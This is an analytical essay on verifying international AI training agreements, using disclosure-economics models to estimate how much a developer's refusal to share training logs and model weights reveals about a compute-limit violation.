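# When AI developers withhold verification data: secrecy costs and what a refusal reveals

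## What a refusal to disclose can mean

Verification, in arms control and in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), means checking whether the parties to an agreement or a law keep its rules. A satellite can photograph a data center and its power lines without the inspected party's help, but much of the checking requires that help, because only the developer of an AI system holds the records of how it built the system. A developer may refuse to hand over these records because they would prove a violation, or because they contain trade secrets that a competitor would pay a great deal for. The two refusals look alike from outside. Since the 1970s, economists and accounting theorists have studied the closely related question of what a buyer or an investor should conclude when a firm could prove something about itself but keeps quiet. Their answer depends largely on how much the firm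 would lose by disclosing it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement under which such a refusal could arise. A training run is the process, often months long, in which thousands of chips adjust a model to its data. Under the agreement, the United States and China require developers to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and they ban undeclared, unmonitored runs of that size. Laboratories and cloud companies keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat compares these records with chip counts and may request access when the evidence points to a breach.

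Suppose that power use at one data center suggests a training run well above the limit, with no declaration on file. The secretariat asks for the training logs and the finished model's weights. The developer refuses, saying that it broke no rule, that these files are its most valuable trade secrets, and that some of the secretariat's staff come from a rival state. In this case the secretariat is the verifier, the body that asks for records and must judge whether the developer kept the rules. The logs, weights and related files are the verification data.

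### The records in dispute

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights and the code that runs them has the model. An architecture description explains how the weights are arranged, including the number of layers, their width, and how many of the weights are used in each step of calculation. Training logs, kept during training, record which chips ran and for how long, how much data they processed, and which intermediate copies of the weights the run produced.

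A verifier needs both the logs and the architecture description to work out the size of a run. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight in use for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model that uses 500 billion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The verifier can compare that figure with the chip time in the logs. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run should take about 87 days, and the developer would need to explain 200 days of logged activity.

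*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) extends this bookkeeping to a whole data center. The operator keeps a registry of everything its chips do. The verifier tests the registry, partly by re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain to hide a violation.

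Answering questions about training data also depends on the logs and the data itself. The weights are poor evidence for this because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, methods for reading the inner workings of frontier models are not yet good enough to verify those workings reliably to another party. Weights are most useful for establishing a model's identity. A safety test proves little if the developer submits a weaker model than the one it deploys, so Scher and Thiergart propose confirming that the weights and code under test match those in training or deployment.

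Files from one run cannot rule out another run that was never logged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses.

The records also contain much that the verifier doesn't need to know. According to Daley, a monitor who wants to know only the size of a run might also learn how fast a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organizes its most valuable industrial process. Even a series of summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. This makes the developer's excuse in the dispute believable, and therefore useful to a violator.

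### Unraveling

The bluntest response to a refusal, which Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to presume that the uncooperative party has broken the substantive rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. They add that the agreement could also make non-cooperation itself a procedural violation. Only the presumption requires an inference about the training run, and its best defense is an argument that economists call unraveling.

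Suppose four developers have each finished a run, using 20, 80, 95 and 105 units of computation. The limit is 100, so three developers complied and one did not. The verifier knows the four sizes but not which developer's run was which, and it considers each size equally likely for any given developer. It makes follow-up inspections more burdensome for runs it believes are larger, so every developer wants the verifier to believe its run was small. Disclosing a log is no burden in itself, and nobody can fake one.

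If all four developers stay silent, the verifier has to assume that each used the average, 75 units. That overstates the use of the developer at 20, so it discloses its logs. The remaining three average a little over 93, so the developer at 80 does better by disclosing too. The last two average 100, so the developer at 95 also discloses. Only the violator is still silent, and the verifier now knows that its run used 105 units without having seen any of its records.

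Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, described the pattern with examples from labor markets, where certification of quality "unravels from the top down". The argument also applies to a single seller. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined one whose boxes hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three". Similarly, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, if a lone developer describes its run only as "no more than 105", the verifier has reason to assume 105.

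*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes such encounters as games of persuasion; one example is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding something, then in equilibrium the regulator adopts "extreme skepticism" and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result. Several are strong, and some bear directly on the dispute over the logs. Grossman's and Milgrom's models also assume that a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, for instance because others can verify what it discloses. If developers can forge logs, an honest log persuades nobody, and the compliant developer gains nothing by producing it. This explains the interest in tamper-evident records and in re-running part of the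 work.

The verifier must also know that the developer has the records. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A developer that can plausibly claim to have deleted its logs, or never to have kept them, has an innocent explanation for silence. A duty to disclose may make missing records more common. Dranove and Jin review theoretical work showing that sellers who must reveal what they find may choose to look less hard. Daley's agreement avoids this problem by requiring developers to generate the records.

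A verifier may also draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or skipped, and another player guessed it. In theory, a skip means the number is 1. Players guessed too high after a skip, and the error persisted over 45 rounds. Guesses improved when the experimenters told players how often holders of each number had reported it, so a verifier with a record of developers' past refusals might judge better than one without.

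### What secrecy changes

The remaining assumption, that disclosure is free, does not hold for the developer of a frontier model. The developer's secrecy cost is what it expects to lose by disclosing, apart from the consequences of any finding against it. Rivals may copy its methods, or a thief may steal the model's weights from the verifier's computers. Accounting theory calls this a proprietary cost.

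Suppose each of the four developers now bears a cost of 12 units if it opens its logs. The developer at 20 still discloses, since a total of 32 is far better than anything it could get by staying silent. The developer at 80 also discloses, because its total of 92 is just below the 93 or so that the verifier would assume if it joined the silent group. For the developer at 95, disclosure comes to 107, but the verifier assumes only 100 if it stays silent alongside the violator. It therefore stays silent, even though it has broken no rule.

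In this outcome, called partial pooling, some developers disclose while others, both good and bad, stay silent. A higher secrecy cost raises the disclosure threshold, the point at which disclosing becomes worthwhile, so more developers stay silent. At a cost of 25, the developer at 80 joins the silent group, and at a cost of 90 nobody discloses.

The verifier can infer less from a refusal as the secrecy cost rises. One developer in four was a violator, so the prior, the probability of a violation before the developer answers the request, was 25 percent. The posterior is that probability after a refusal. With free disclosure, the posterior was 100 percent. At a secrecy cost of 12, one of the two silent developers is a violator, so the posterior is 50 percent. At 25, it is 33 percent. At 90, it equals the prior of 25 percent, and the verifier has learned nothing from the refusal.

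Whether 50 percent is enough to find a violation depends on the standard of proof, which is the posterior probability a verifier must reach before making that finding. Fifty percent falls just short of "more likely than not." A body whose findings can trigger sanctions between nuclear powers would presumably require a much higher probability.

In the example, the verifier knows the possible run sizes, the share of violators and the secrecy cost. In a real dispute it would have to estimate all three, and a violator can claim a high secrecy cost as easily as a compliant developer can. The cost would also differ between developers, and may well be highest for those with the most advanced methods, who are also the most likely to train near a compute limit. If so, presuming that developers who refuse to disclose are guilty would put the heaviest burden on the compliant firms with the most to lose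 from disclosure.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid the outright demand for logs and weights that started the dispute. Baker and colleagues want a verifier to establish which models, data and code a developer used on thousands of chips over several months. They describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They limit their survey to methods that could protect models, data and code from theft.

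The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a digest of Scher and Thiergart's work, likewise supports keeping logs for later audit and favors checks that do not expose code, weights or training data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a lower-level method that records a computing cluster's traffic as raw evidence of what the chips did. Verifiers need this evidence before they can judge whether a declaration is correct.

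Confidentiality has this standing partly for diplomatic reasons. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors could distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. AI computing is in some ways a harder case than missile silos, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard the tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

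Daley answers with a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

Unraveling is a further reason to want verification that reveals only whether a run stayed under the limit. The secrecy cost would fall, so fewer compliant developers would have reason to refuse, and a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. Cryptographic proofs and secure audit rooms are attempts at this kind of verification.

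Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN board reports that expert opinion on building verification hardware that rival states could rely on ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, still describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

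No international agreement on AI training with inspections of this kind is in force, so no developer has yet refused an inspector under one. The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes any means of verification or enforcement (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The available evidence on refusals comes from models of disclosure, from company filings and laboratory games that involve a similar choice, and from reviews that AI developers have voluntarily undergone.

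## Why firms stay silent when disclosure is costly

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) built the standard model of how disclosure costs lead to silence. It replaces the four developers with a continuous range of firms, which lets us calculate which ones disclose.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015), a set of lecture slides, explains Verrecchia's version. A manager receives a signal about an asset's value and decides whether to publish it before traders set a price. Publishing lowers the asset's value by a fixed amount, called the proprietary cost. Verrecchia proved that there is exactly one equilibrium for any positive cost. In that equilibrium, no firm would gain by changing its decision, and traders are right on average about silent firms. The disclosure threshold rises with the cost, as it does for the four developers.

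The cost of disclosure may also shrink over time, and Zhu suggests this may be linked to the delays observed in financial reporting. A developer that refuses to hand over the logs of a current training run might agree two years later, once its methods are no longer worth copying, but a violator would still have something to hide. A verifier that repeats its request would therefore learn more from a second refusal, though perhaps too late to act on it.

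### Where disclosure stops

Let x be a firm's value and c its cost of disclosing. A firm that discloses ends up with x − c. A silent firm gets the average value of all silent firms, because investors cannot tell them apart. At the threshold T, a firm does equally well either way:

T − c = the average value of firms below T

Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average x among firms below T is then T/2, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives the same result.

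When disclosure costs 0.1, the lowest fifth of firms stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.1. A firm worth 0.15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05. A firm worth 0.25 discloses because it keeps 0.15. When disclosure costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, since even a firm worth 1 would be left with at most 0.5, the average value of all firms.

The cost stops the unraveling partway. Suppose investors at first believe that only firms worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and so pay 0.2 for a silent firm. Any firm worth more than 0.3 then does better by disclosing, even after paying the 0.1 cost. The remaining silent firms are worth 0.15 on average, so firms above 0.25 disclose too, and then those above 0.225. The cutoff keeps falling by smaller amounts but never goes below 0.2, so firms worth less than that stay silent.

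How many firms stay silent depends on the cost relative to the spread of values. If values ran from 0 to 2 instead, then at a cost of 0.1 only the lowest tenth of firms would stay silent.

Disclosure also makes firms poorer as a group. Investors are right on average, so the average price of a firm before costs is 0.5 whatever the firms do, and each disclosure costs c. When c is 0.1, four in five firms disclose, and the average loss across all firms is 0.08. Smith concludes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. By the same logic, compliant developers have reason to lobby against a disclosure rule even if most of them would disclose once it was in force, so their opposition is weak evidence that they have something to hide.

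### From firm value to compliance

In a compliance dispute, x can stand for the treatment a developer would receive if the verifier knew its whole record. Zero is the worst treatment, perhaps losing access to advanced chips, and 1 is the best, perhaps routine approval with few inspections. Because x is uniformly distributed, it also gives the developer's rank, so a developer at 0.2 has a better record than a fifth of its peers. The secrecy cost is measured on the same scale. If the best treatment is worth $1 billion more to a developer than the worst, a cost of 0.1 is $100 million.

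Suppose the lowest-ranked share v of developers are violators. All violators stay silent as long as 2c is at least v. Silent developers are a share 2c of all developers, so the probability that a silent developer is a violator is v/(2c). With a prior of 5 percent (v = 0.05), the results are as follows.

| Secrecy cost (c) | Developers that stay silent | Probability that a silent developer is a violator |
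|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 5% |

As the secrecy cost rises, a refusal quickly becomes weaker evidence of a violation. When that cost is a twentieth of what is at stake, a refusal is as likely to come from a compliant developer as from a violator. When it is a tenth, three in four refusals come from compliant developers.

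The model fits AI developers imperfectly in several ways. In the model, treatment improves smoothly with the record, so a developer just inside the rules fares barely better than one just outside. In practice, a finding of violation would more likely bring a sudden drop. This matters when 2c, the share of developers that stay silent, is smaller than v, the share in violation. At a disclosure cost of 0.01 and with 5 percent of developers in violation, only the lowest 2 percent stay silent. The violators ranked between 2 and 5 percent disclose proof of their own violations to avoid being mistaken for worse offenders. Few developers would do that if any finding of violation brought heavy sanctions, so the next section treats violation as a yes-or-no matter.

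The verifier in this model also responds to its average estimate of the silent group, as an investor would, but a body that must meet a standard of proof might do nothing at a posterior of 25 percent and impose sanctions at 95 percent. The model also lets firms choose whether to disclose, whereas a developer under a legal duty may face a penalty for refusing, which offsets part of its secrecy cost.

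In his survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) says the "thorniest problem" with the early work is its assumption that managers want to raise the firm's current share price, even at the expense of its future value. If they do, shareholders might be better off forbidding voluntary disclosure. This long-standing objection to the model matters less for AI developers, who have a clearer reason to care what a verifier believes now, because inspections and sanctions depend on it.

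The assumption of a single, publicly known cost is harder to defend, because secrecy costs differ between developers and a verifier can only estimate them.

### Missing records

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) explained why firms may stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing. In their model, some firms have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none, so investors cannot tell them from firms hiding bad news. Because the uninformed firms are of average quality, their presence raises the price investors will pay for shares in any silent firm, and informed firms with poor results stay silent to get that higher price.

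For a verifier, the uninformed firms are developers that lack the records it wants. Let q be their share, and suppose that they are as likely to have complied as other developers. If x is again uniform between 0 and 1, developers that do have records stay silent when x is below a threshold of √q/(1 + √q). When a quarter of developers lack records, the threshold is one third. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no records and 25 of the other 75 choose to stay silent. The average x among these 50 is one third, which is what a developer at the threshold would get by disclosing.

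The silent share of all developers is √q, so when a few developers lack records, many more stay silent. If only one developer in 100 lacks records, nine of the other 99 stay silent too. With a prior of 5 percent, half of these ten silent developers are violators. Missing records at one developer in 100 thus weaken the inference from silence as much as a secrecy cost of 0.05 for every developer. This strengthens the case for the record-keeping duty in Daley's agreement, and for checking early that developers meet it.

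The two explanations call for different remedies. Treating firms with good records much better than firms with bad ones reduces silence caused by disclosure costs, but not silence caused by missing records. In the second case, Smith explains that for normally distributed values, a wider spread makes the worst hidden results worse. Outsiders then value silent firms less, and the threshold for disclosure falls in exact proportion to the spread, so the share of firms that disclose stays the same.

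Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, as when a firm redacts a contract it must file with the US securities regulator. The missing-information model suits clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. A frontier developer surely has its AI model's weights and architecture, but it may no longer have complete logs from a run two years ago. The choice between the cost and missing-information models may therefore depend on which file the verifier requests.

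### Costs that only the developer knows

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations in one model. Each firm knows its own cost of disclosure, while investors know only how costs vary across firms. If every firm has the same cost, the model reduces to that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, it reduces to that of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, because a firm with an infinite cost stays silent just as a firm with nothing to disclose does. The cost can also be negative, for example when a firm faces a penalty for silence.

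Let P be the price investors put on a silent firm. A firm discloses if x − c is at least P, so the silent firms are those with x below P + c. For investors to be right on average, P must satisfy

P = E[x | x < P + c]

where the right-hand side is the average value of the firms that stay silent at that price. With x uniform and a fixed cost of 0.1, the solution is P = 0.1, as before.

When costs vary, two developers with identical records may respond differently. Suppose half of all developers have no secrecy cost and half have a cost of 0.2, so the average is still 0.1. Solving the equation gives a P of about 0.14. Developers with no cost disclose if they rank above 0.14, and the others only if they rank above 0.34. About 24 percent now stay silent, up from 20 percent when everyone's cost was 0.1. With a prior of 5 percent, the posterior falls from 25 to about 21 percent, so uncertainty about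 the cost slightly weakens the inference in this example. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that, when costs are normally distributed, more uncertainty reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large.

They also show that a positive cost need not lead any firm to stay silent, contrary to common belief. If values cannot fall below zero, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists whenever no firm's cost exceeds its own value. Investors who expect every firm to disclose can treat a silent one as worthless, so any firm with value left after paying the cost will disclose. A cost equal to a quarter of each firm's value meets this condition, but a fixed cost does not, because it exceeds the value of the firms worth least.

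Developers are unlikely to meet the condition. A developer with the worst possible record gains nothing by disclosing it, so even a small secrecy cost keeps it silent. If secrecy costs are highest for developers close to a compute limit, the condition fails by a wider margin.

Full disclosure can also survive a fixed cost if values have no lower limit and very bad outcomes are fairly common. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which, for any threshold in the bottom half of the range, the average value of the firms below it is exactly one unit lower than the threshold. A firm at the threshold therefore gains one unit by separating itself from them, so a disclosure cost of less than one unit never deters it. A verifier might be in a similar position if a hidden run could be a hundred times over the limit, but only if the consequences grow with the size of the violation. Once sanctions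 reach a ceiling, suspicion of a larger violation adds nothing to the penalty for silence.

### More than one reasonable reading of silence

The equation has one solution in the uniform example but can have several for other populations of firms. In an example from Bertomeu and colleagues, one third of firms have values clustered around 2.7, two thirds have values clustered around 7.4, and disclosure costs 3. The price of a silent firm can then be about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8.

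At a price of 2.9, investors assume that silent firms come almost entirely from the weaker cluster. Most firms in the stronger cluster then disclose, which makes the assumption correct. At 5.8, investors assume that silent firms come from both clusters, so most strong firms stay silent and this assumption is also correct. The firms and their costs are the same in both cases, but about a third of firms stay silent at the lower price and about 97 percent at the higher one. If the lowest 5 percent of these firms were violators, the probability that a firm refusing to disclose was a violator would be about 15 percent at the lower price and barely above 5 percent at the higher one.

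In the solution with a price of 3.7, a small rise in the disclosure cost oddly leads more firms to disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues choose among the solutions using a test called neologism-proofness, which Farrell (1993) proposed for settings where talk is free. An equilibrium fails the test if firms could upset it by introducing a new message that investors would have good reason to believe.

If investors pay 2.9 for a silent firm, one such firm could announce, without proof, that they should pay 5.8. The firms that would gain from this claim are exactly those with x − c below 5.8, and their average value is 5.8. Investors who accept the claim are therefore right on average, so the strict reading fails the test. The same argument rules out every reading except the one that gives silent firms the highest price, which also produces the least disclosure. It rules out full disclosure whenever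 an equilibrium with some silence exists.

This rule favors the most lenient reading of a refusal, which developers would also prefer. Smith shows that when a fixed-cost model has two equilibria, no firm does worse in the one with less disclosure. Firms that are silent in both get a higher price there, firms that switch to silence do so because it earns them more, and firms that disclose in both get the same.

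It is less clear whether the rule applies to a verifier. Thousands of investors cannot commit themselves to a strict reading of silence, but a single verifier perhaps could, if the agreement set out in advance how to interpret a refusal and developers believed it. Even then, the verifier could only choose among readings that prove accurate once developers have responded to them. The uniform example with a fixed cost has only one such reading, and a verifier that presumed every silent developer guilty when disclosure costs 0.1 would be wrong three times in four.

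### What earnings forecasts show

Managers often publish forecasts of the coming year's earnings, and investors later learn the actual figure whether or not managers published a forecast. Researchers can therefore estimate how bad the withheld news was. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms, measuring earnings by how far they differed from what analysts expected.

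Firms published a great deal of bad news, although with one fixed cost no forecast should fall below the threshold. According to the fitted equation, the chance that a firm had issued a forecast was about 30 percent if its earnings were one standard deviation below expectations, 34 percent if they matched expectations, and 38 percent if they were one standard deviation above. The differences are small partly because managers could not foresee their earnings exactly.

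The estimated cost of disclosure averages 1.8 standard deviations of the earnings surprise, but it varies widely across firms, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If costs are normally distributed, as the model assumes, about a third of firms would gain from disclosing even if it did not affect their share price. Silence lowered investors' estimate of earnings by 0.11 standard deviations, so they treated it as only slightly bad news in this market.

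These figures depend on the assumption that a firm's disclosure cost is unrelated to its earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues find that if the two move together, the data fit a range of costs, with no way to tell which is right. A verifier would face the same difficulty with AI developers, whose secrecy costs probably vary with the size of their training runs. Earnings forecasts are also a mild case of costly disclosure, since publishing one reveals far less than handing over a model's weights.

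### When the verifier misreads the records

The calculations so far assume that a verifier understands whatever a developer discloses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's doubts about reading the inner workings of frontier models suggest otherwise. A companion paper, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), keeps the cost fixed but adds a random error to what investors see. The firm knows its value exactly but does not know how investors will read its report.

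Suppose, as an extreme case, that a verifier is so bad at reading logs that it learns only whether a developer handed them over. It has to treat every developer who discloses as an average discloser, and every silent developer as an average silent one. On the scale from 0 to 1, if the lowest tenth of developers stay silent, they average 0.05 and the others average 0.55. The gap is 0.5 wherever the cutoff between silent and disclosing developers falls, so at any cost below 0.5 every developer prefers to disclose, including the worst violator. When the verifier read the records perfectly, a cost of 0.1 was enough to keep a fifth of developers silent.

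Smaller errors also make disclosure more attractive to firms with poor results, because a firm just above the threshold benefits when investors mistake it for a better one. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that when firm values are normally distributed, there is always a positive cost below which every firm discloses. For example, every firm discloses when the cost and the typical error both equal one standard deviation of firm value.

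Above that cutoff there are two equilibria, one with much disclosure and one with little. If reports are completely unreadable, the cutoff is about 1.6 standard deviations. At a cost of 1.8, about 83 percent of firms disclose in the first equilibrium and about 17 percent in the second. Raising the cost to 2 increases disclosure to 91 percent in the first and reduces it to 9 percent in the second.

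A higher disclosure cost can lead more firms to disclose because the firm at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If disclosure costs that firm more, it must also bring a larger gain over silence. When most firms already disclose, the gain can grow only if the silent group shrinks to a few firms with very low values, which makes silence more damaging. The effect is weaker when values have a floor, because the floor limits the damage from silence. If values are limited at both ends, a high enough cost stops all disclosure. Sanctions on developers also have limits, so a verifier shouldn't count on higher secrecy costs to produce more cooperation.

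If verifiers do misread records, a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence that an agreement is working. Violators may hand over their logs because they expect the verifier to misunderstand them. The verifier would then receive few refusals and would have to find the violations in records that it reads badly. Better tools for reading logs could make refusals more common, because developers with mediocre records would no longer benefit from being confused with better ones. Bertomeu and colleagues find that more accurate reports reduce disclosure in the equilibrium with little disclosure, but increase it in the other equilibrium.

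The model assumes that firms care only about the average price they can expect, so an occasional bad misreading does them no special harm. A compliant developer, however, might refuse to disclose data solely because a false finding could bring severe sanctions.

The paper also examines certifiers that charge for their reports, with environmental ratings as its main example. Firms that can secretly make their own reports harder to read make them unreadable. In the cheapest equilibrium for firms, about 86 percent of them still pay a fee of roughly 1.85 standard deviations for a certificate that shows only that they bought one. They pay because investors would otherwise assume the worst about them. Private auditors of AI developers could end up selling similar certificates if buyers and regulators check only whether a developer has had an audit.

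### Costs that come from rivals

A fixed disclosure cost stands in for what other people do with the information. Wagenhofer (1990) modeled this directly, with a rival that acts against the firm if it believes the firm is worth more than a certain amount. In Suijs's summary of the results, full disclosure is always an equilibrium and total silence never is. In some cases there is also an equilibrium in which firms withhold both bad news and fairly good news. Firms with fairly good news stay silent to avoid provoking the rival. This works because firms with bad news are silent too, and if the rival knew that only good firms were silent, it would act against all of them. Firms with excellent news may disclose and accept the harm. When Suijs adds even a small fixed cost, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium.

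Darrough and Stoughton (1990) considered a firm that wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. In Smith's account, the firm discloses everything if the market is already optimistic or entry is cheap, because the newcomer will probably enter anyway. If the market is pessimistic or entry is expensive, the newcomer's decision may depend on what the firm discloses, and some or all firms keep quiet. By analogy, a developer loses little by opening its records if its methods are already widely known, but it could lose a great deal if the records confirm that an approach works when rivals were unsure.

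The results of such models depend heavily on their assumptions. Verrecchia analyzes one in which two firms make the same product and only one knows how strong demand will be. Disclosing good news leads the rival to produce more, which is costly to the informed firm. Yet under his initial assumptions the informed firm discloses everything, because both the rival and investors read silence as weak demand, and there is no fixed cost of disclosure to stop the unraveling. A case for secrecy based on what competitors would learn is therefore incomplete unless it also accounts for what they would infer from a refusal.

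## How many innocent refusals are enough to hide a violator

When a violation is a yes-or-no matter, what a refusal proves depends mainly on how often compliant developers refuse.

The refusal penalty, L, is everything a developer expects to lose by refusing to disclose its records: fines, lost access, sanctions and damage to its reputation. Suppose the records would prove any violation, and a developer would lose more than L if a violation were proven. Every violator then refuses. A compliant developer refuses if its secrecy cost, c, is greater than L, and discloses otherwise. The innocent refusal rate, r, is the share of compliant developers for which c is greater than L.

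### From a refusal to a probability

Take 1,000 developers, 100 of them violators, so that the prior is 10 percent. All figures here are illustrative. If r is 20 percent, 180 of the 900 compliant developers refuse alongside the 100 violators. The verifier receives 280 refusals, and 36 percent of them come from violators. In general,

posterior = v / (v + (1 − v)r)

The top of the fraction is the share of all developers that are guilty and refuse, and the bottom is the share that refuse for any reason. The posterior is 100 percent if r is zero, as in unraveling, and equals the prior if r is 100 percent.

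The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 10 percent is odds of 1/9. A refusal multiplies the odds by 1/r, so when r is 20 percent they rise fivefold to 5/9, a probability of 36 percent, as before.

To find a violation, the verifier needs a posterior of at least s, the standard of proof, or odds of s/(1 − s). The refusal just meets that standard when r equals

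r* = [v/(1 − v)] / [s/(1 − s)]

This critical innocent refusal rate is the prior odds of a violation divided by the odds the standard requires. If a larger share of compliant developers refuses, the verifier cannot find a violation from a refusal alone.

With a prior of 10 percent, r* is 1/9 for a standard of 50 percent, 1/27 for 75 percent and 1/81 for 90 percent. At the 90 percent standard, the verifier can tolerate at most 11 innocent refusals among the 900 compliant developers. At this standard, the limit depends only on the number of violators, so it would still be 11 if there were 9,000 compliant developers and 100 violators.

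A verifier would also struggle to learn whether r is that low. To be 95 percent confident that r is below 1/81, the verifier would have to see about 240 compliant developers disclose without a single refusal. If only a dozen companies train near the limit, that evidence may never exist, and asking the same dozen companies 20 times would not be equivalent to asking 240 different ones.

The prior is also a problem when rival states run the verifier together, because they may disagree about it. Suppose r is 37 percent, and one government's prior is 10 percent while the other's is 30. After the same refusal, the first government puts the probability of a violation at 23 percent and the second puts it at 54. Both agree that the refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 2.7, but only the second now thinks a violation is more likely than not. A joint body would do better to report the factor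 of 2.7 and let each government apply it to its own prior.

### Turning refusal rates into money

The refusal rate depends on how secrecy costs compare with L. Suppose the costs of compliant developers follow an exponential distribution, in which small costs are common and larger ones steadily rarer. The mean secrecy cost, m, then fixes the whole distribution, and the share of compliant developers with costs above L is

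r = e^(−L/m)

where e is about 2.718. Silence blends in once r exceeds r*, which happens when

m > L / ln(1/r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a refusal penalty of $1 billion and a prior of 10 percent, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Standard of proof (s) | Critical innocent refusal rate (r*) | Innocent refusals tolerable among 900 compliant developers | Mean secrecy cost above which silence blends in |
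|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/9 (11.1%) | 100 | $455 million |
| 75% | 1/27 (3.7%) | 33 | $303 million |
| 90% | 1/81 (1.2%) | 11 | $228 million |
| 95% | 1/171 (0.6%) | 5 | $194 million |

All the cutoffs are well below the penalty. When the mean secrecy cost is $228 million, half of compliant developers have secrecy costs under $158 million, less than a sixth of the penalty for refusing, and nearly 99 percent disclose. The roughly 1 percent who refuse are enough to stop the verifier from meeting a 90 percent standard.

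In the base case, the mean secrecy cost is also $1 billion, and 37 percent of compliant developers refuse. About 331 compliant developers therefore refuse along with the 100 violators, so the posterior probability that a refuser is a violator is only 23 percent. The request still helps, because 569 developers clear themselves and the verifier can concentrate on the other 431.

These calculations hold L fixed, but a developer's loss from refusing depends partly on what the verifier concludes from the refusal. Suppose m is $400 million and the standard is 75 percent. If the verifier concludes nothing from a refusal, L stays at $1 billion, about 8 percent of compliant developers refuse, and the posterior is 57 percent. That is below the standard, so the verifier is right not to find a violation. Now suppose the verifier announces that it will treat every refusal as a violation, and that such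 a finding adds another $1 billion to the loss. Fewer than 1 percent of compliant developers then refuse, and the posterior rises to 94 percent, so the harsh policy is also justified.

The harsh policy works only if developers believe the announcement before they decide, and only if a proven violation costs more than the new $2 billion loss. Otherwise some violators would do better to confess. The policy also fails at higher secrecy costs. In the base case, doubling L to $2 billion lowers r to 14 percent and raises the posterior to 45 percent, so a verifier that kept its promise to treat refusals as violations would still be wrong more often than right.

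### A fatter tail of costs

The exponential distribution makes very large secrecy costs rare, which may be wrong for an industry where one company's unpublished method could be worth more than all the others' combined. A simple alternative with a fatter tail is a form of the Pareto distribution in which the share of compliant developers with costs above L is 1/(1 + L/m)². The mean is still m, but more developers have very low costs and a few have enormous ones.

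In the base case, the fatter tail makes a refusal more informative. Only 25 percent of compliant developers refuse, because more of them have low secrecy costs, and the posterior probability that a refuser is a violator is 31 percent instead of 23 percent. The effect reverses when the penalty is large compared with the average secrecy cost. At a mean cost of $200 million, the innocent refusal rate is 0.7 percent with the exponential distribution and 2.8 percent with the fatter tail, and the posteriors are 94 percent and 80 percent.

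The cutoffs become $500 million, $238 million and $125 million for standards of 50, 75 and 90 percent. The tail therefore matters most to a verifier with a strict standard. It is also the hardest part of the distribution to measure, because it consists of a few companies with unusual secrets.

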